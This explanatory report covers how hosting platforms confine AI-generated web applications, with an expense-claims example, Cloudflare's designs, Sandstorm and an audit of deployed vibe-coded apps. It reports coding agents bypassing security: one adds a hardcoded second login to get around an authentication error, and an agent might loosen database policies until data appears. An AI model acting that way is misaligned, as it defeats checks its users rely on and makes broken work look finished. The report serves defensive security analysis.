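# Platforms that keep authentication, authorization and isolation out of AI-written software

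## What it means to keep security decisions out of AI-written code

Some companies now sell services that turn a plain-language description into a working web application. A language model writes the program, and the company's hosting system, the platform, runs it. Any such application needs checks on who is using it, what that person may see or change, and what the program itself may access. These checks can be part of the AI-written code, as they usually are in hand-written web software, or the platform can enforce them outside the code, so that the limits apply even where the code is wrong.

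### From a description to a running application

The *Quick start* guide from Lovable, one of the larger services, shows a newcomer how to build and publish a café website in about ten minutes of hands-on time. The newcomer types a paragraph about the café, waits a few minutes for a first version, asks for changes in ordinary words, clicks every button in a preview and presses Publish. None of the steps involves reading code. One more prompt can add a login and a database later. Google's AI Studio offers much the same. In one tutorial, the reader describes an app for a running club, and the service generates it with Google sign-in and a database and puts it online.

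Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people who build software with AI on Lovable describe their roles as non-technical, and that they build internal tools and HR platforms, among other things. The company reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026).

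The practice is usually called "vibe coding", a term from a February 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reproduced in Willison (2025). Karpathy described accepting every change without reading it, and thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". The habit has since spread to software that companies depend on. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, split evenly among non-developers, novices and professionals. Non-developers were the only group to report never checking the code before using it, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, including its flaws, so the non-developers seem to have known the risk but been unable to act on it.

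The speed of coding agents makes the problem worse. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), they produced 400 web applications at a median of 175 seconds each, far faster than even an expert could read them. Replit's *Shared responsibility model* tells customers that they own the generated code and should read it, especially the parts that handle authentication. This is sound advice for programmers, but people who use Replit because they cannot program would probably struggle to follow it. The code does need checking. Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the 200 deployed applications they audited.

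### One request, from browser to database

Take a company whose office manager describes an application for expense claims. The company wants these rules:

- Staff must log in.
- Employees see their own claims.
- Managers approve the claims of the people who report to them.
- Nobody approves their own claim.
- A claim over $5,000 needs two approvals.
- Everyone sees the average claim for the month.

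Ana, an employee, clicks on claim 1043. Her browser sends the application's server a request with the claim number and the token she received when she logged in. Part of the application runs in her browser, where she can inspect, change or bypass it, so Lovable tells authors that browser code should never make security decisions. Even if the application hides the Approve button from Ana, she can still send the approval request.

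The server first handles authentication, which means establishing who is making the request. It verifies that the token is genuine and has not expired, and concludes that the request comes from Ana. It then handles authorization, which means deciding whether Ana may do what she has requested. (Usage of these words varies, and NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards agency, warns that many terms in digital identity have no single consistent definition.) If Ana changes 1043 to 1044 in the address bar, she still passes authentication, so a server that checks only her login will send her Ben's claim.

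The server then queries the database, which accepts connections only from programs that present a password. The password is a secret, a string that gives access to anyone who has it. Every visitor can see a secret in browser code. Ana cannot see a secret kept on the server, but the program holds it and can leak it, for example by printing it to a log. In a common setup, that one password opens every row of every table, so the database cannot distinguish a query for Ana's claims from a query for Ben's.

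The expense application shares the platform's machines with many others. Isolation prevents one application from reaching the others, their data or the network, except where the platform allows it. In *AI Vibe Coding Platform*, a design from the cloud company Cloudflare, each application runs in its own sandbox with its own database, and the platform filters outgoing requests, which is called egress control. Isolation keeps a faulty expense application out of the payroll system, but it doesn't protect Ben's claims from Ana, because both employees' claims are in the same database.

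### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Traditionally, the application's own code contains the checks. The function that returns a claim compares the claim's owner with the logged-in user and sends an error if they differ. The function that records an approval looks up the claimant's manager, compares the amount with $5,000 and counts the approvals so far. Code can express all six rules, but every function has to contain the right checks. Suppose the office manager later asks for a button that exports claims to a spreadsheet, and the model writes a function that checks that the user is logged in but not that they own the claims. Every employee can now download every claim. Testing the button will not reveal the mistake, because the export works without the missing check.

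A second arrangement takes the rules out of the application code and has the platform enforce them. The generated code or its author still supplies the rules. Row-level security, a feature of databases such as PostgreSQL, works this way. The rule that employees see their own claims becomes a short statement attached to the table:

```sql
CREATE POLICY own_claims ON claims
  FOR SELECT USING (employee_id = current_employee());
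```

Here `current_employee()` stands for a function that returns the identity the platform has verified. The database applies the condition to each row of every query made in Ana's name, so the faulty export function produces a spreadsheet of only Ana's claims. Lovable, whose applications use this feature, describes it as a final layer that holds even when the other code fails.

But the policy still has to be correct. Lovable creates basic policies automatically and asks authors to review and adjust them. If the model writes `USING (true)`, the database returns every row to everyone. An office manager who cannot read the application code probably cannot read the policy either, although a colleague or an automated tool has far less to check when the policy is a few lines per table. The policy also affects the monthly average. If the app calculates it in Ana's name, the result covers only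 her own claims, so the author needs a separate database function with wider access that returns only the average. Lovable also advises keeping complex business logic out of policies, so the $5,000 rule would tend to end up back in application code.

The platform can also supply both the rules and the enforcement. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform*, a design for companies whose employees build their own tools, treats AI-written code as untrusted and places protection "at the platform level, not the code level". Staff log in through the company's existing identity system before a request reaches the application, and a platform component in front of the application checks the user's role. The code can use only the database the platform has attached to it. Another component adds any passwords to outgoing requests, so the code never holds them. In the expense application, this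 means outsiders cannot get in, and the code cannot reach payroll data and has no passwords to leak.

All of this concerns who may enter the application and what the application may use. Once Ana is inside, the code still determines which claims she sees, unless the platform also divides the data by person. Cloudflare documents a way to divide data for its Dynamic Workers, which are small programs that a trusted program loads on demand. In Cloudflare's example, the trusted program gives each one a storage object tied to a single customer's prefix. If the prefix were Ana's employee number, the export function could reach only her claims, and nobody would have to write a rule about expenses. Ownership of this kind is general enough for a platform to supply ready-made, and reporting lines may be too, if the company directory records them. The $5,000 threshold is a business rule specific to this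 company, so somebody there has to state it.

A real application can mix all of these: platform login, row policies that the model wrote, and a spending threshold in code.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The idea of taking access decisions away from the program that wants the access is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, worked on a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs for it. Anderson assumed that some of those programs would be hostile. The study's answer was a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a running program to reach data, other programs or devices with what the program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

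1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must run on every access, including those of the operating system itself.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, and so be sure that it is correct.

Checks inside AI-written code meet none of the requirements. The model may rewrite or drop a check the next time the author asks for a change, the export function runs no check, and the existing checks are scattered throughout the program. Row-level security does much better, since every query in Ana's name passes through the database and the policies are short, but it is vulnerable to tampering. If the AI agent that writes the application can also edit the policies, a complaint that the manager's page is empty may lead the agent to loosen a policy until data appears. The agent cannot change rules that the platform supplies, but a large cloud platform has difficulty meeting the requirement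 of smallness.

Anderson insisted on smallness because the operating systems of the time ran as a single block with full privileges, so an error anywhere in more than 100,000 instructions could undo the protection. Security engineers later used the term "trusted computing base" for all the code that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Its contents depend on the guarantee and on the design. For example, if application code enforces the rule that employees see only their own claims, the trusted computing base includes the platform, the database and every server function in the application, because any function that holds the database password can read any row. Row-level security removes the functions from the trusted computing base but leaves the policy in it. If the platform also supplies the policy, the trusted computing base contains no AI-written code.

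Having less code to trust is only part of the gain. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a similar split for device drivers written by language models, in which the generated driver only suggests commands and a fixed, hand-written mediator carries them out. The paper does not claim that this requires less trusted code than the alternative, which is to prove each driver correct. It argues that every regenerated driver would need a new proof, while the mediator stays the same. The argument carries over well to web applications, where people may ask for changes several times a day.

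### Capabilities

A platform can also limit a program by controlling which resources it can name. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. A program cannot request a resource without a capability for it. Under the more familiar access control list, each resource has a list of permitted users, and any program can request any resource by name, though the request may be refused.

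The bindings on Cloudflare's platform follow this idea. A binding is an object that the platform places in a program's environment at deployment, already connected to one resource, such as the claims database. According to Cloudflare, the program cannot leak a password because it never sees one, and it starts with no access to anything. Cloudflare also says that connecting a program to a database grants the permission in the same step, which removes the temptation to give every program access to everything.

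Bindings also stop server-side request forgery. Suppose the expense application lets employees paste the web address of a receipt, and the server fetches the image. An attacker pastes the internal address of the payroll service instead. On a network where internal machines trust one another, the server fetches the payroll page and displays it as a receipt. With bindings, the ordinary fetch function reaches only the public internet, and the payroll service has no address the attacker could type. Cloudflare notes an exception for programs that sit in front of a customer's own web server, which the fetch function can reach directly. It also wrote that bindings were not yet a complete capability system, because one program could not pass a binding to another. A trusted program does pass on the storage objects for Dynamic Workers, which partly fills that gap.

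### The central claim

The case for these platforms rests on one claim: a flaw in AI-written code should give an attacker no authority beyond what the platform had already granted. To put it more exactly, let G(a, u) be the set of operations that the platform permits application a to perform on behalf of user u. Let E(P, u) be the operations that actually take effect when program P runs as that application for that user. The claim is that for every possible program P,

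E(P, u) ⊆ G(a, u).

P does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit stays the same even if the model rewrites the program or an attacker takes control of it. This works only if the platform itself establishes who u is. If the code reports the user's identity to the platform, a flaw in the code lets an attacker pick any u, and the limit widens to everything any user may do. Per-user authorization outside the code therefore needs authentication outside the code too.

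The claim can also be true while providing almost no protection. If the platform gives the expense application access to its whole database regardless of who is logged in, G contains every expense claim, and the faulty export function leaks them all without exceeding its grant. The protection therefore depends largely on how narrowly a platform can define G while still letting the application work.

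The claim also does not cover mistakes within the permissions granted. If Ben is Ana's manager, clicks Reject, and the code records an approval, the code has not exceeded Ben's authority. Hu and colleagues give a similar example of a disk driver that receives an order to write at block 100 and proposes block 200. Both addresses are legal, so a check on permissions alone passes the command. Their mediator would catch the error because it holds the original order and compares the two. This requires a specification of what each operation should do, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that specification or a driver that does nothing. The design has no implementation or measurements so far. The equivalent for expense claims would be a platform that receives Ben's click itself and has a definition of what rejecting a claim means.

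## Where current platforms place login, permissions and secrets

How much a platform protects depends on how narrowly it can define G, the set of operations it lets an application perform for a user. Platforms differ a good deal in this, and most public information about them comes from their vendors. A reference architecture or launch announcement is good evidence of what the designers intended, but not of how often the controls fail in use or whether customers set them up correctly.

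### One request through Cloudflare's enterprise design

Suppose the company in the example builds its expense application on Cloudflare's enterprise design and publishes it at `expenses.example.com`. When Ana clicks on claim 1043, her request passes through several programs before she gets an answer, and a language model wrote only one of them.

The request first reaches Cloudflare Access, a login gateway at the edge of Cloudflare's network, in front of the company's applications. Access connects to the company's existing login system, such as Okta or Google Workspace, through SAML or OIDC, which are standard protocols for passing proof of a login between systems. If Ana has no valid login, Access blocks the request before any generated code runs. Access covers the whole domain, so any new application generated there also requires a login, even if the model wrote no login page.

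The next component is the dispatch worker, a small program that runs on Cloudflare's servers. According to Cloudflare's *How Workers for Platforms works*, it is the entry point for every request to the platform. It reads the hostname, finds the application called `expenses` among the generated ones, and calls it. Before the call, it can check Ana's role or limit how many requests she sends, and afterwards it can change the response. The platform's operator writes the dispatch worker, so its checks stay in place when the model rewrites the expense code.

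The role check is coarse because the dispatch worker sits outside the application and has only the request and Ana's identity to go on. It can decide whether Ana may use the expense application at all. It could also reserve approvals for managers by refusing everyone else's requests for `/approve`. But the model chooses the application's addresses, so the rule would stop protecting approvals if next week's version moved them to `/claims/decide`. Whether Ana may open claim 1043 depends on who filed it, which is recorded in the database. The dispatch worker could look that up, but then the operator would be writing the expense application's permission logic by hand.

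The generated code runs third, as a "user worker" in Cloudflare's terms. Cloudflare's *Worker Isolation* says the default, untrusted mode, is best when customers control the code. In this mode, applications never share a cache. The expense code can use its bindings, here the claims database, and send external requests.

Those requests pass through the fourth program, the outbound worker. Once a manager approves a claim, the expense code has to send a payment order to the company's accounting service, which accepts only requests with a secret token. The code sends the order without the token. The outbound worker intercepts it, checks the destination against a list of permitted ones, adds the token from a separate store and forwards the order. With an outbound worker in place, Cloudflare also switches off raw network connections, so the code cannot bypass the filter by opening its own connection.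 Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes the same arrangement for containers, a heavier kind of sandbox that coding agents often use.

### Secrets that the code can use but not read

An attacker who takes over the expense code cannot copy the token and use it later from another machine. During the attack, however, the outbound worker will add the token to any request that passes the filter, which could include a payment order to the attacker's own bank account. The damage therefore depends on what the token permits and how closely the filter examines each request. A smaller risk is that the accounting service repeats the request's headers in an error message, which would reveal the token to the code unless the outbound worker removes it from the response.

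Examining requests closely is hard because a filter has to interpret the full meaning of every call, and HTTP requests have many headers and parameters that might matter (Varda, Pai and Gupta, *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*). The paper recommends giving the code a few purpose-built functions instead. For the expense application, the operator might write a function, called as `payClaim(1043)`, that looks up the amount and Ana's bank details. The generated code then cannot specify another account. The code could still pay a claim that nobody approved, unless the function also checks the approvals.

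The operator has to get all of this right, and Cloudflare's own documentation contains an example of how easily it goes wrong. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Outbound Workers* is supposed to attach a token only when a generated application contacts `api.example.com`. But the sample compares that name with an address that the dispatch worker passed along, which is the address the *visitor* asked for. It never looks at where the outgoing request is going. If an operator copied the sample unchanged and then published an application at `api.example.com`, the outbound worker would attach that application's token to requests to any host at all. The equivalent sample in Cloudflare's *Egress control*, which covers Dynamic Workers, tests the outgoing address:

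```js
// request.url is where the generated code is trying to go
const url = new URL(request.url);
if (url.hostname === "api.example.com") { /* attach the token */ }
```

That second sample also adds a header naming the customer the code is running for. The gateway takes the name from the platform and overwrites anything the code put there, so the code cannot pose as another customer.

The outbound worker also misses some outgoing traffic, although the enterprise design describes it as controlling all of it. According to its documentation, it does not intercept requests from Durable Objects, which are Workers with a permanent name and their own storage, or requests over connections on which the application identifies itself with a certificate. An operator who adds a Durable Object to an application, perhaps to support live collaboration, needs another way to control its traffic, and would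 have to read a note at the bottom of the documentation page to learn this.

### Databases and resource limits

In the enterprise design, the platform creates separate storage for each application and attaches it as a binding. The storage can be a D1 SQL database, a KV key-value store, or an R2 bucket for files. If a mistake in the expense application's code lets a visitor run arbitrary SQL, the visitor can reach the expense claims but no other application's data.

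Companies will also want applications that use data they already have, and Cloudflare offers connections to existing databases and internal systems. A binding limits the code to one database, but the account behind the binding determines which tables and rows the code can reach. If an administrator connects the personnel database through an account that can read all of it, every generated application with that binding can read all of it too. Cloudflare addresses misconfigured connections by allowing only those that an administrator has explicitly attached, but this does not restrict an attached connection that has more access than it should.

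Cloudflare's *Durable Objects in Dynamic Workers* (2026) describes a newer feature that puts a supervisor program above each application. The operator writes the supervisor, which receives every request first, loads the generated code and passes the request on. The supervisor and the generated code each have a small SQLite database, and the generated code cannot read the supervisor's. Cloudflare suggests using the supervisor for logging, billing and storage limits. It would also be a natural place to keep the list of people who may open the application. In Cloudflare's example, the generated code has no network access.

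The dispatch worker can also cap how much processing time each call to an application uses and how many further requests the call makes. The operator can set different caps for different teams or kinds of application. When the expense code exceeds a cap, it stops with an error that the dispatch worker can log. The caps help keep a program stuck in a loop from disrupting other applications or running up the bill. They are a weak defence against data theft, since a single request can carry a whole table of claims.

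Before publication, employees who build in the browser already work in a sandbox with the same kind of outgoing filter, and the company can add automated checks or a human review before an application goes live. Employees can also run a coding agent on their own laptops and push the result to Cloudflare, but then the sandbox applies only from the push onward.

### One copy of the application per document

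All of these controls stop at the edge of the application. Inside it, Ana's and Ben's claims are still in one database, and the generated code chooses which to show. A platform can control more by making the application smaller.

Kenton Varda tried this at Sandstorm, a startup whose platform dates from 2014 and survives as an open-source project. Sandstorm summed up the idea as "Containerize data, not services". In a text editor on Sandstorm, each document is a separate "grain" with its own copy of the editor, data and container, instead of one program storing everybody's documents. The platform keeps the list of people who may open each grain. Sandstorm told developers to make the grain the unit of sharing, and named EtherCalc, a spreadsheet, as an app that had no access control of its own. To make escape from a container harder, Sandstorm (2014) also began to disable operating-system functions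 that web servers don't need and that had been a source of vulnerabilities.

Varda later created Cloudflare's Workers, and in 2026 revived the design for AI-written software. In the conference talk *Gadgets*, Varda (2026) demonstrated a home screen that resembles an office suite, except that every item is a small application, called a gadget, with its own code. Each slide deck, for example, is a separate gadget.

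In an ordinary slide service, one program can read every customer's deck, so a single function without the right check exposes them all, as in the faulty export of expense claims. A gadget's code has access to only one deck. If Ana changes the number in the address bar, she reaches a different gadget, and the platform checks her against that gadget's list before any generated code handles her request. Because the platform decides who may open each deck, the model that writes the code cannot get that decision wrong.

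The application *a* in G(a, u) is now one deck instead of the whole slide service. The bound E(P, u) ⊆ G(a, u) held before too, but for the slide service it allowed the theft of every deck, while for a gadget it allows the theft of only one, by someone who already has permission to open it. The deck's owner clicks Share, as in Google Docs, so nobody had to write an access rule for slides.

Users can also share a gadget's code without its data, as a "blueprint" from which others can start their own gadgets. Each of them can then ask an agent to change their copy, which was Varda's main reason for the design. On an ordinary web service, everyone runs the version on the developer's server, so one user's changes would affect all the others.

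The confinement has two halves, because part of each gadget runs in the browser:

- The browser part runs in a null-origin frame. Browsers use a page's origin, roughly its web address, to decide which cookies and stored data the page may read. A null origin matches no other page, so the gadget cannot read the platform's cookies. A further browser setting prevents it from contacting outside servers. It can only pass messages to the platform's page around the frame, which relays them to the gadget's own server code.
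- The server part runs as a Dynamic Worker with no network access. It can answer its own browser part and use its own storage.

Varda gave an example of why both halves matter. The agent preparing the talk's slides needed a drawing of a cloud, but the slide editor could draw only boxes and arrows. The agent added a field to the editor for SVG, an image format that can contain JavaScript. On an ordinary website this would be a serious security hole, because anyone who can add a drawing could run a script in other people's browsers and use it to act in their accounts. In a gadget, the script runs in the frame and can reach only the deck it came from.

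The design added more overhead to Sandstorm than it does to Gadgets. Varda and colleagues say a typical container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of memory, which is a lot for opening one document. Dynamic Workers use isolates, the lightweight sandboxes in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes.

The platform can decide who may open a document, but those people often have different rights to it. On Sandstorm, the person sharing a grain picks a role for the recipient, such as viewer or editor. Each role is a bundle of permissions that the app defines. The platform records who has which role and passes this information to the app with each request. The app has to enforce it, so a faulty text editor could still let viewers type.

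Expense claims are harder to fit into this design than slide decks. The company could make each claim a gadget that Ana shares with her manager, and Ana then couldn't open Ben's claims. But Ana and her manager both need to open Ana's claim, so the gadget's code must still stop Ana from approving it and count the approvals on claims above $5,000. Computing the monthly average is harder still. Each gadget holds only one claim, so another program has to read them all, and a bug in that program could expose every claim.

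### Cloudflare OS and its Gatekeepers

A gadget with no network access is safe but of limited use to a company until something connects it to the company's other systems. In *How we're rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS*, Rhea, Cloudflare's chief information officer, describes a salesperson there who had built a "SuperApp" with AI and asked for production access to about a dozen internal systems, as well as administrator rights to deploy it. Rhea wanted employees to have such tools, provided that nobody gets more access through an AI tool than they have without it.

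In May 2026, Cloudflare gave its staff the first version of a system that connected agents to company systems through MCP, a common standard for offering tools to AI models. Jones and Carter explain in *Cloudflare OS* that this version could expose confidential data when people shared their work. MCP identified the tools an agent could call, but not the documents or tables the agent had read with them. An agent might therefore build a dashboard from a confidential table and reveal the table's contents to anyone who received the dashboard. Cloudflare rebuilt the system around gadgets and released it as open source under the name Cloudflare OS, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 5 August.

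Every agent and application in Cloudflare OS starts with no access. An agent can request a particular resource, and if the user grants it, the generated code receives a binding to that resource. Behind the binding is a Gatekeeper, a program written for one outside service, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, that stands between that service and everything on the platform. The Gatekeeper holds the password, applies the policy and records what the code reads. Jones and Carter give the example of an agent that may read the list of issues in one GitHub repository but not its source code, and that needs a person's approval before it merges a change. An outbound worker with a GitHub token would have to infer all this from raw HTTP requests, whereas the Gatekeeper gives the code a short list containing only the functions it allows.

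The Gatekeepers also use these records when somebody opens a shared workspace or anything an agent produced in it. They check that this person has access to every resource the agent read, so the dashboard doesn't open for people who may not see the table. After a sensitive read, the platform can also immediately stop the agent from writing to other systems, inviting collaborators or sending requests out. InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026) quotes Varda as saying that no bug in a gadget could give recipients access they lack, because they already have permission for each connected resource.

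This guarantee is much stronger than the enterprise design's, because it covers individual people's access to company data and doesn't depend on the generated code. It also rules out some things the company may want, such as letting everyone see the monthly average. The agent has to read all the claims to calculate the average, and most employees aren't allowed to do that, so the sharing rule would stop them from opening the result. To let them see it, the company needs a Gatekeeper that offers the average as a separate resource, which employees can read without access to the claims. Somebody has to write that Gatekeeper and decide, for example, that an average over two people's claims reveals too much.

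Gatekeepers are therefore a large addition to the trusted computing base. Each service needs its own Gatekeeper, which has to be updated when the service's interface changes, and an error in it affects every application that connects through it. If a company has a language model write its Gatekeepers, its security again depends on AI-written code being correct. There will still be far fewer Gatekeepers than applications, and they change less often, so a competent person could realistically review them. Even a correct Gatekeeper enforces only the access that somebody grants through it, and InfoQ's editor noted in response to Varda's claims that wrongly configured grants remain a risk.

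Blueprints carry a similar but smaller risk. Jones and Carter say that a new copy has none of the original's stored data, conversation history, credentials or connections. But the copy would include anything the agent wrote into the code, such as a customer's name in a heading.

Rhea reports that thousands of employees use Cloudflare OS every week and built more than 4,000 apps and tools with it in 30 days. These figures only measure adoption, but they show that people will accept the platform's restrictions. That matters because salespeople who don't want to use a secure platform will go back to asking for passwords.

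### How other makers divide the work

Platforms from other companies differ in which checks they enforce themselves and which they leave to the generated code. The generated code can nearly always add checks of its own, and this is seldom harmful, since an extra check can only refuse something the platform would have allowed. Whether the code can skip an important check determines how much a mistake by the model can expose.

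Ema, which sells an application builder to companies, controls who can open an application at the platform level. *App Permissions* explains that a person needs a role in an application to open it. The application's managers assign the roles, and workspace administrators are automatically managers of every application. A file in the application defines the available roles, and Ema leaves the meaning of each role to the developer. In the expense application, Ema would keep out anyone without a role and reliably record that Ana is an employee and not a manager. The application would still have to refuse an employee's attempt to approve a claim. If the model leaves that check out of a function, Ana's role does not restrict what she can do through it.

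Zite builds on Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers. Its customers describe an application in a chat and never see the code. According to Varda and colleagues, each automation runs in its own sandbox, with access only to the services and libraries it needs. If the expense export and the payment function run separately, a bug in the export cannot send payments. But the export needs access to the claims, and the sandbox does not determine which of them are Ana's.

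Lovable enforces permissions closer to the data, through the row-level security described earlier. The generated code cannot skip those rules on an ordinary query, a guarantee that neither Ema's roles nor Zite's sandboxes provide on their own. But the rules may be wrong, and a server function with wider access, like the one for the monthly average, can bypass them.

| Platform | Who may open the application | Who may see which record | What the generated code can skip |
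|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's enterprise design | The platform | The generated code | Any check on individual records |
| Cloudflare OS | The platform, for each gadget | The platform, through separate gadgets and Gatekeepers | Rules between people who share a gadget |
| Ema | The platform, through roles | The application's code | Checks on what each role may do |
| Lovable | A login that the author adds | The database, under rules specific to the application | Checks in server functions with wider access |

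The choice depends on the kind of application. A team that makes documents, dashboards and small personal tools loses little by giving each one its own gadget. An application built around one large shared table, such as expenses or customer records, needs access rules for individual rows, and Lovable's design has an obvious place for them. The two approaches could be combined by putting row rules in the gadget's database, but the model might then be writing the rules again.

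### Whether bugs inside the sandbox matter

In the Gadgets talk, Varda argued that security bugs in the generated code do not matter because the sandbox prevents them from leaking data. This is wrong in a few ways that matter in practice. The conference's written version of the talk concludes more carefully that a bug need not give anyone authority beyond the gadget's boundary, as long as the isolation, the message channels and the granted capabilities all work as intended. That is close to what the design can guarantee.

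The best evidence in Varda's favour comes from Sandstorm, which ran ordinary web applications inside its grains. Sandstorm (2016) reviewed publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Etherpad, WordPress, Roundcube, ShareLaTeX and Tiny Tiny RSS, and concluded that the platform had wholly or partly mitigated 95% of them before anyone discovered them. Sandstorm kept a list of these "non-events", which also includes Linux kernel flaws that could otherwise have let an app escape its container.

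The number is impressive, but Sandstorm did the analysis itself, and "partly" may mean that the remaining problem is trivial or serious. WordPress had too many vulnerabilities to examine them all, so Sandstorm counted only those with a severity score of 6 or more. Experienced programmers wrote the applications, and AI-written code may have a different mix of flaws. Still, the analysis tested the idea on bugs that real developers made without Sandstorm in mind, which makes it stronger evidence than a design document. If most flaws in AI-written code are also missing access checks, a platform of this kind should remove a large share of them.

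The remaining risks are mostly between people who share a gadget. Suppose Ben and Ana work on the same slide deck, and Ben adds a drawing that contains a script. The script cannot contact Ben's server, but it can show Ana a box that looks like the company's login page. If she enters her password, the script can save it in the deck, where Ben can read it without any data leaving the sandbox. A bug can also delete or corrupt the deck, which may be as bad for its owner as a leak. These risks are tolerable for a deck shared among three colleagues, but for an application open to the whole company they are closer to the ordinary risks of web software.

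An application can also cause the platform to grant access it shouldn't. *forSharingAccidentally* (Weisz, 2025), a post on the Sandstorm project's news site, reports that several Sandstorm apps allowed unauthorized access to grains through API tokens, which let outside programs connect to a grain. The apps had used a Sandstorm feature called offer templates, and Weisz attributes the mistake to permissive defaults and unclear documentation. Sandstorm's containers worked as intended, but an application that can invite outsiders in through the platform still has some control over access. Designers of such a feature therefore have to assume that applications will use it carelessly.

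Platforms also have bugs. Varda (2017) reported the findings of an outside review of Sandstorm. One flaw let a user with permission to create grains read some of the server's own files, because the code that packed a grain into a backup archive accepted line breaks in file names. Varda rated the severity as low because such files rarely contain secrets, and Sandstorm fixed the flaw. Because the flaw was in the platform, it affected the whole server and not just one application's users.

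Configuration can also undo the confinement. The `globalOutbound` setting controls whether a Dynamic Worker can reach the network. If the operator sets it to `null`, every attempt to connect fails, but if the operator leaves it out, the generated code inherits the network access of the program that loaded it. A platform that relies on blocking network access for safety can therefore lose that protection through one missing line, while its applications would keep working as before.

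Finally, isolation depends on the sandbox being secure. Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs are more common in V8 than in the software that separates virtual machines. Cloudflare's hosted service adds protection around V8, including fast security updates and a second sandbox that, according to Cloudflare, has an empty file system and no network access. Companies that run Cloudflare OS in their own Cloudflare accounts get these protections, but people who host it themselves get workerd, the open-source version of the runtime. Cloudflare warns that workerd "is not a hardened sandbox" and that anyone using it to run possibly malicious code must put it inside something stronger, such as a virtual machine. The walkthrough *How workerd, the Cloudflare Workers runtime, is built* adds that Cloudflare does not publish its full security systems with the runtime, so self-hosters have to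 supply their own. Varda demonstrated Gadgets on a laptop running workerd and plans to run the platform in a basement to control the lights and music, where a bug in a gadget may be serious unless there is a virtual machine around it.

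## Audits of deployed AI-written applications

The value of these controls depends on what goes wrong in AI-written applications. The best evidence so far is the audit Deng and colleagues published in June 2026, because they tested suspected flaws against the running applications instead of only counting a scanner's warnings.

### How the audit worked

Nobody labels applications as vibe-coded, so Deng and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that two tools leave behind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a folder called `.claude`, and Lovable puts its name in a page's metadata. The search returned 74,800 projects. The researchers removed those that were very small, very large, barely documented or not really applications, which left 38,078. They then kept only the 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least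 90% of all commits and lines of code. Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers audited a random sample of 200 of the live applications.

Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. They produced 11,150 reports of suspected flaws. Merging duplicates and keeping only flaws that AI had introduced left 2,125. Another agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach the faulty code and tried to build a harmless test against the live site, which cut the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently read the code and checked the site, keeping a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. This left 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%.

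This procedure is good at removing false alarms, but it could still miss flaws. Two outside researchers audited 20 projects without seeing the agents' reports and found no flaws that the agents had missed. With only 20 projects, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 15%. The agents also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. Juice Shop is well known, so the models had probably seen some of the answers in training, although some of the flaws were disclosed after their training ended.

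The table sorts the flaws by the categories of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a standard list of web security risks. The last column is an assessment of a platform that handles login, separates each person's data and keeps secrets away from the code.

| Category | Flaws | Critical or high severity | Applications affected | Effect of such a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 268 | 64% | Prevents many |
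| Injection | 199 | 147 | 54% | Limits the damage |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 125 | 51.5% | Prevents most |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 88 | 36.5% | Prevents exposed keys, leaves bad encryption |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 61 | 36.5% | Prevents some, moves some to the operator |
| Supply-chain failures | 73 | 45 | 28% | Mostly limits the damage |
| Four other categories | 179 | 46 | – | Leaves most alone |

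Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two flaws, and those with more than 20,000 lines averaged about twelve. But the smaller applications had almost four times as many flaws per thousand lines.

### Eight ways the flaws arose

Two authors also went through the code and history behind every flaw and labelled how it came about. They settled on eight causes:

| Cause | Flaws | Example |
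|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 | A page displays text from outside without making it safe |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 | The browser stores secret tokens in an encoding that anyone can reverse |
| Incomplete change propagation | 110 | New routes check for a key, but 11 old ones don't |
| Function-fix side effects | 100 | The agent adds a second login to get around an error in the real one |
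| User-dependent security | 72 | The user uploads a database backup to a public project |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 | The login accepts any password, with a note to add the check later |
| Hallucination | 13 | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, then continues without encryption |
| Insecure instructions | 9 | The project's instructions say to disguise a secret key with a Caesar cipher |

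The largest cause, with 55% of the flaws, is unstated requirements that the application seems to work without. The faulty export button in the expense application would belong in this category. The category is broad and does little to explain why a model left out a particular check. The count for insecure instructions is probably too low, because Deng and colleagues could identify this cause only if the instruction survived in the project's files or comments.

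A route is an address on the server together with the function that answers it. In this application, the agent wrote a function that rejects requests without a valid key, but applied it only to a new group of routes whose addresses began with `/api/v1`. The 11 existing routes were outside that group, so anyone could still call them. Testing only the new routes would not have revealed the problem, because the check worked there. A platform login that covers the whole domain, like Cloudflare Access, would have protected all 11 without anyone having to remember them.

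The second login is a more awkward case for platforms because the application already had a professionally written one, from Supabase, a hosted service that supplies databases and login. When Supabase returned an authentication error, the agent wrote a new route with a fixed username and password in the code. The error went away, but people could now get in without the Supabase login. A platform therefore has to put its login in front of every request, where the agent cannot change or bypass it.

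### The share a platform could remove

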